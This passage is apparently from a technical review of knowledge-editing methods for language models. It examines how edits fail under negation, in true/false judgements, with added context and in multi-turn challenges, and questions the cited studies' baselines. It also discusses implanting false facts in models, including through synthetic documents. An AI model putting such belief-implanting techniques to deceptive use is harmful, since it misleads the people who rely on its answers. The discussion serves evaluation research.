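In the first three rows, the model usually gives the edit's object whether or not the prompt contains "not". The other eight methods did about the same. Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets, but this isn't true of Wiki-Counterfact, where by their own figures Llama-3 gave the edit's object after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases. The edits were somewhat weaker on that dataset, but the drop from 98% to 78% on the plain prompt is too small to explain the drop from 69% to 6% on the negated one. Liu and colleagues don't explain the exception, which may depend on the phrasing of each dataset's prompts.

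#### How would an unedited fact do?

The high scores after "is not" need a baseline, because language models may handle negation badly even for facts they learned in training. If an unedited Llama-3 completed "The capital of France is not" with "Paris" 70% of the time, the edited facts would be behaving like ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues don't compare the edited scores with such a baseline.

"Not" comes after the subject's name, so an edit made at that name produces the same altered vector in both prompts, and only later processing can take "not" into account. This is also true of unedited facts that the model retrieves at the subject's name, so word order alone doesn't set edited facts apart. The difference may be that an edit pushes the model towards the new object too strongly for later layers to override.

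One of the nine methods, MEMIT with LTI, partly tests whether overly strong edits cause this problem. LTI is the remedy for overfitting tested in EVOKE, and it weakens the push toward the edited answer. It reduced the rate of edited answers after "is not" from 69.4% to 66.9% on CounterFact and from 60.0% to 56.9% on MQuAKE. The method also succeeded slightly less often on the plain prompt. Excessive strength therefore seems to explain only a little of the problem, unless LTI left most of the excess in place.

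The last column of the table is better evidence than the second, because it needs no assumption about how models handle negation. An unedited model asked for Darrieux's mother language should say French. An edit trained on the statement that Darrieux's mother language isn't English makes the model say English. This answer contradicts the training statement, and the same thing happened in more than four-fifths of cases on CounterFact.

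A locate-then-edit method works this way because it searches only for a value that makes the object likely after the prompt, and never uses the claim as a whole. A value that promotes "English" wherever Darrieux's name appears meets that goal as well as a value that is sensitive to "not".

Liu and colleagues compare model editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an input flips a model's output without changing the input's meaning. They argue that in both cases the search finds the easiest way to produce the desired output, which need not involve meaning. They consider this problem intrinsic to model editing.

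That conclusion goes further than the evidence. ROME's search already includes a term that keeps the answer to a neutral prompt from changing, and a similar term could do the same for a negated prompt. If the search had to raise "English" after "is" while holding the predictions after "is not" fixed, raising "English" after both would no longer be enough. Such an edit might still fail on some other construction, but none of the nine methods appears to train on negated prompts in this way, so their failure doesn't show that the approach can't work.

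The number of edits also complicates the result, because after 2,000 edits a model may have become worse at processing "not" in general. Repeating the test after a single edit would show how much of the effect comes from this accumulated damage.

#### Asking for a verdict

Liu and colleagues also asked edited models to judge whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. After the edit, the correct response is "true", a word the edit did not target. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, success on CounterFact was 93.4% when the model had to produce the new answer and 37.3% when it had to judge a statement containing it. On zsRE, the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%.

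These figures also lack a baseline. The unedited model would presumably call some of the false statements true, and an edit's effect is the increase over that rate. Comparing the methods gives a hint of the effect's size. On Wiki-Counterfact, the nine methods got the model to produce the new answer in 6.4% to 61.6% of cases, but the share of correct verdicts stayed between 12.9% and 18.8%, and the least effective method had the highest share. If edits influenced the verdicts, the more effective methods should have scored higher. The roughly constant share may be the rate at which Qwen calls such statements true without any edit.

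On CounterFact, by contrast, the four methods that most often produced the new answer also had the four highest shares of correct verdicts, though the differences are small. Edits may therefore have shifted the model's judgement a little on CounterFact and hardly at all on the other dataset.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *The Future of Facts*, a fine-tuned model still accepted an old answer that it no longer generated. Testing only generation or only judgement therefore misses part of what an edit did.

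### When the old answer comes back

If an edit changes the fact itself, the model should also keep giving the new answer when related topics come up. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when the prompt contains certain added context. They tested seven editing methods with three kinds of context, each of which brings up the old answer before the question.

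After AlphaEdit edits that had worked perfectly on the plain prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went back to the old answer in 72.53%, 68.18% and 34.52% of cases under three kinds of context. For ROME, the figures were 54.95%, 61.74% and 38.37%.

Xie and colleagues first ran all their candidate cases and kept those that met their definition, so the test set consists of facts already known to be vulnerable. These rates are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often edits in general are superficial. The sets are also small. The published percentages fit totals of about 90 prompts for two kinds of context and 264 for the third, which gives a standard error of around five points for the smaller sets.

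#### Which parts of the model carry the old answer?

To find out how the old answer returns, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model once on the plain prompt and once with the added context. They then repeated the plain run, replacing the hidden state at one token and one layer with the corresponding state from the run with context. If the replacement brings back the old answer, that token and layer are a place where the context has its effect.

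The replacements mattered in two places. At the last token of the subject's name, replacements in the early layers made the new answer less likely. At the last token of the whole prompt, replacements in the later layers had a larger effect, making the old answer more likely than the new one.

Early decoding, which Yan and Jia applied to lists, helped separate these effects. At the subject's name, the context held back the new answer, but the new answer still ranked above the old one. The old answer took the lead at the end of the prompt, where some attention modules in the later layers raised its probability a lot, while the MLPs consistently lowered it. Xie and colleagues traced the increase to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, and to particular directions in the heads' output matrices. They conclude that these encode the original knowledge.

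This would help explain why experiments on reversing edits recovered many old answers from the edited weights. ROME and MEMIT alter MLPs in the early and middle layers and don't change the attention weights. If some of the old association is in the later attention heads, the edit can't remove it.

But attention heads also copy words from earlier in a prompt, and in these tests the context brings up the old answer. A head that makes "French" more likely after a passage about French may only be copying the word, which would not show that the model had kept the old fact. A test with context about a third answer, such as Spanish, could separate copying from memory. If the edited model switched to Spanish as readily as to French, copying from the context would explain the switch.

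#### Context that leaves the old answer out

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024; a different group from the one behind PEAK) placed the subject's Wikipedia profile before the question in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. They removed the old answer from the profile so that the model could not simply copy it. They then measured how often Llama-7B gave the new answer and how often it went back to the old one. The table gives percentages for CounterFact.

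| Prompt | ROME: new answer | ROME: old answer | MEMIT: new answer | MEMIT: old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question, no context | 74.7 | 2.2 | 78.2 | 2.0 |
| Original prompt after the profile | 55.7 | 26.3 | 81.2 | 14.5 |
| Prompt with a pronoun for the subject, after the profile | 21.3 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 27.3 |
| User raises doubts | 16.9 | 40.7 | 24.2 | 33.9 |

After ROME edits, the old answer returned in about a quarter of cases. The context didn't contain it, so the model must have supplied it from its weights. Replacing the subject's name with a pronoun weakened the edit further. This is also consistent with an edit that works through a subject key, because the question itself no longer contains the name.

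Even this doesn't quite show that the original fact survived intact, because the model may be inferring the old answer from other information it has stored about the subject. For example, a profile of Danielle Darrieux that never mentions French will still mention films made in Paris, and a model with no stored information about her native language could infer French from that.

Ma, Ju and colleagues took 50 facts that MEMIT had successfully edited in Llama-2-7B-chat and had GPT-4 play a user who approached each one through related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the edited model eventually returned to the old answer, and in another 22% it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. In one case, the edit had made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*. The model correctly said that Dawkins is a biologist and then gave confused answers about the book.

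This confusion is partly reasonable. A person who came to believe that a biologist had written a horror novel would also find it odd. A single false fact contradicts many true ones around it, so it is reasonable for a model that uses all of them together to reject it. A real change, such as the election of a new president, usually contradicts less. Tests that use false facts may therefore make edits look more fragile than they would be in practice.

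The figures for raising doubts about the model's answer are the least informative. Ma, Ju and colleagues used two kinds of challenge, one of which suggests the old answer. With IKE, which only adds text to the prompt, the model returned to the old answer in 49.3% of cases, about what would happen if the model gave in whenever the user suggested that answer. Chat models may also abandon facts they learned in training when a user objects, so interpreting these results requires a comparison with unedited facts.

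### The methods side by side

No method does well on every test. The table combines results from different models and question sets, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. The last two columns give the lowest and highest scores across the three kinds of context that Xie and colleagues used. A dash means that column's study did not include the method.

| Method | Reversed fact, implicit (GPT-J) | Reworded question (Llama-7B) | New answer after "is not" (Llama-3-8B) | Other subjects unchanged (Llama-3-8B) | Old answer returns (Llama-3-8B) |
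|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4.16 | – | – | 34–52 | 29–49 |
| MEND | 6.40 | 9.6 | – | 40–51 | 34–35 |
| ROME | 0.00 | 74.7 | – | 83–85 | 38–62 |
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 78.2 | 69.4 | 83–87 | 37–53 |
| PMET | – | – | 76.0 | 88–92 | 39–70 |
| AlphaEdit | – | – | 73.1 | 88–92 | 35–73 |

The last two columns suggest a trade-off that Xie and colleagues don't discuss. Fine-tuning and MEND disturb other subjects the most, and the old answer returns least often after their edits. AlphaEdit and PMET (another locate-then-edit method) disturb other subjects the least, and the old answer returns most often after their edits in two of the three contexts. A narrower edit may leave more of the old association in place for the context to bring out. This pattern is tentative because it rests on so few methods, and MEMIT doesn't fit it perfectly.

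If the trade-off is real, a method can't avoid it just by making edits stronger or weaker. Fine-tuning gets its lower rate of return partly by making the new object more likely everywhere, which is no closer to changing the fact.

All the methods in the table learn the new fact from a prompt and an object, with at most a few rewordings or random openings. Researchers could instead fine-tune a model on a large set of documents written as if the new fact were true. Some documents would state the fact in reverse, some would deny the old answer, and others would mention only the fact's consequences. For example, documents about Darrieux's English childhood would change the related facts that otherwise suggest the old answer, French.

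Such training would directly teach much of what the tests in this section look for, so a good score would mean less if the documents contained the same kinds of sentence as the test. To show that the change went beyond wording, researchers would have to leave some kinds of sentence out of training, such as negated ones, and then test the model on them with "is not". They would also need to ask about other French actresses, since a model that had learned to answer "English" for all of them would pass every test on Darrieux.
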